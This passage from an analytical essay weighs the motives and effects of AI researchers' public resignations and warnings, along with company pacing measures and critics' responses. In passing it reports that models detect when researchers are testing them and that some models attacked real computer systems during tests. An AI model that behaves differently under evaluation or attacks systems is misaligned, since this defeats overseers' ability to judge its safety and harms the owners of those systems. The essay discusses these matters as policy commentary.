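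Hubinger and Marks made no comparable sacrifice. A determined critic could say that they want credit for candour while keeping their salaries. Yet they wrote while their employer was preparing to sell shares to the public, and they could not have been sure how investors would react to a head of alignment saying there was no plan. It is hard to judge from outside how much they risked, particularly as their chief executive soon agreed with much of what they wrote. Sacrifice is also a weak test of motive, as the cases of Ines and Martin showed.

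A public resignation can also benefit the person who resigns, by making him known to journalists, publishers and future employers. Coxon said that he was leaving the industry, which counts a little against the suspicion that he resigned for such benefits. Sceptics pointed out that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an article quoting him 18 minutes before his own posts appeared, so he had evidently arranged the publicity. That is equally consistent with vanity and with wanting a warning to be heard. His conduct over the next few years, after reporters have lost interest, should be better evidence of his motives.

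### What the public learned

Much of what Coxon said was already known. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan mentions, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger.

Coxon added the claim that the people in charge are more frightened than they sound. An outsider couldn't check it, and a former employee of four months' standing might have been exaggerating. Then Hubinger and Marks confirmed much of it under their own names. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan was probably the most informative thing anyone said that week, since finding a plan is close to being his job. His 10 per cent estimate deserves less weight, because it is a personal guess about something that has never happened, and other serious researchers put the figure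 far lower.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asked what a noisy departure achieves beyond attention, and whether Coxon would have done more good by raising his concerns inside the company. The best answer is that his posts prompted Hubinger and Marks to speak, since theirs were replies to his, though they might have published something similar later without him.

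Publicity also had a drawback. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that warnings like Coxon's leave people unsettled and unsure what to do. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from inside Anthropic more shocking than the resignation, and treated them as something close to a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. His reaction is understandable. If a man says that his company's product may kill your children and then goes back to his desk, his honesty is not much comfort. He owes an account of what he is doing there, and Marks gave his in a single sentence, which is short for so serious a claim.

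### Limits set in advance

Neither those who left nor those who stayed did well at saying in advance what would make them resign. Coxon told Axios that he left because of the pressure to win, combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor, for instance because they now detect when researchers are testing them. He doesn't seem to have said beforehand what would make him go. Marks explained why he stayed without saying what would make him leave.

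In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) did name a limit for the whole company. He defended continuing on the ground that AI can be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But the limit applies only if people who have spent years and a great deal of money acting on the belief that AI can be built safely come to doubt it. It would be easier to hold them to the limit if they had said which test result or kind of accident should change their minds.

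Outsiders could supply some of that discipline. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators invited by the company can do so. He argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei had cited as a precedent, matter only because a government can punish the bank. He also noted in September that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", which went ahead. In November Amodei partly met the first objection by proposing laws that would let the government block dangerous models.

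### Who does the work now

Nobody seems to have reported who replaced Coxon or Sharma. Coxon was making models more capable, which he thought harmful, so by the replaceability calculation his leaving probably helped a little, even if Anthropic soon replaced him. Sharma was working on safeguards, so his leaving made things worse if his successor cares less or knows less, unless Sharma found something more useful to do.

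By the same reasoning, Coxon could be right to resign and Marks right to stay, though they agree about the danger. Marks's work is meant to make the models safer, and his replacement might worry less about the danger. Critics who accuse either man of acting for the sake of his own conscience would have to explain why his choice doesn't follow from weighing the consequences.

The blogger who wanted Coxon to work from within overlooked that, given his job, Coxon would have needed a transfer before he could help in the way the blogger had in mind. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company has since moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more powerful, including pretraining, to projects such as alignment. If Coxon had stayed, he might have been one of them.

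### What followed

Within about two days of Coxon's posts, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but he had started before Coxon resigned. Before 8 September, OpenAI and Anthropic had also taken steps to pause some training while they investigated models that had attacked real computer systems during tests. Amodei's phrase about pacing the frontier came from the July letter, which his first essay links to.

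The November essay described more definite measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the quality of alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this is due to Coxon, the letter, the attack on Hugging Face or plans Anthropic already had.

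Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they suspect this is slightly too low. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. He thinks the 14-day wait would be more effective. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would put off the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

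Others were scornful. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal that someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon should slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the reasoning behind Anthropic's existence. Amodei holds that a careful company at the frontier pulls its rivals towards better practices, but Mowshowitz answers that it also pulls them towards superintelligence.

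Amodei argues from Anthropic's hiring that a company's practices can influence its competitors. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, people who resign and say why should also have some influence, and more if they name a practice the company could change.

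The estimate of two or three days covers only the delay itself. It excludes whatever the hundred reassigned employees achieve and whatever Anthropic does with the six weeks. A short delay in which the company fixed a serious security weakness would be worth more than a long one in which it did nothing. Anthropic could make it easier to judge how well it used the time by publishing, before training starts in January, the standard it was waiting to meet and the evidence that it has met it.
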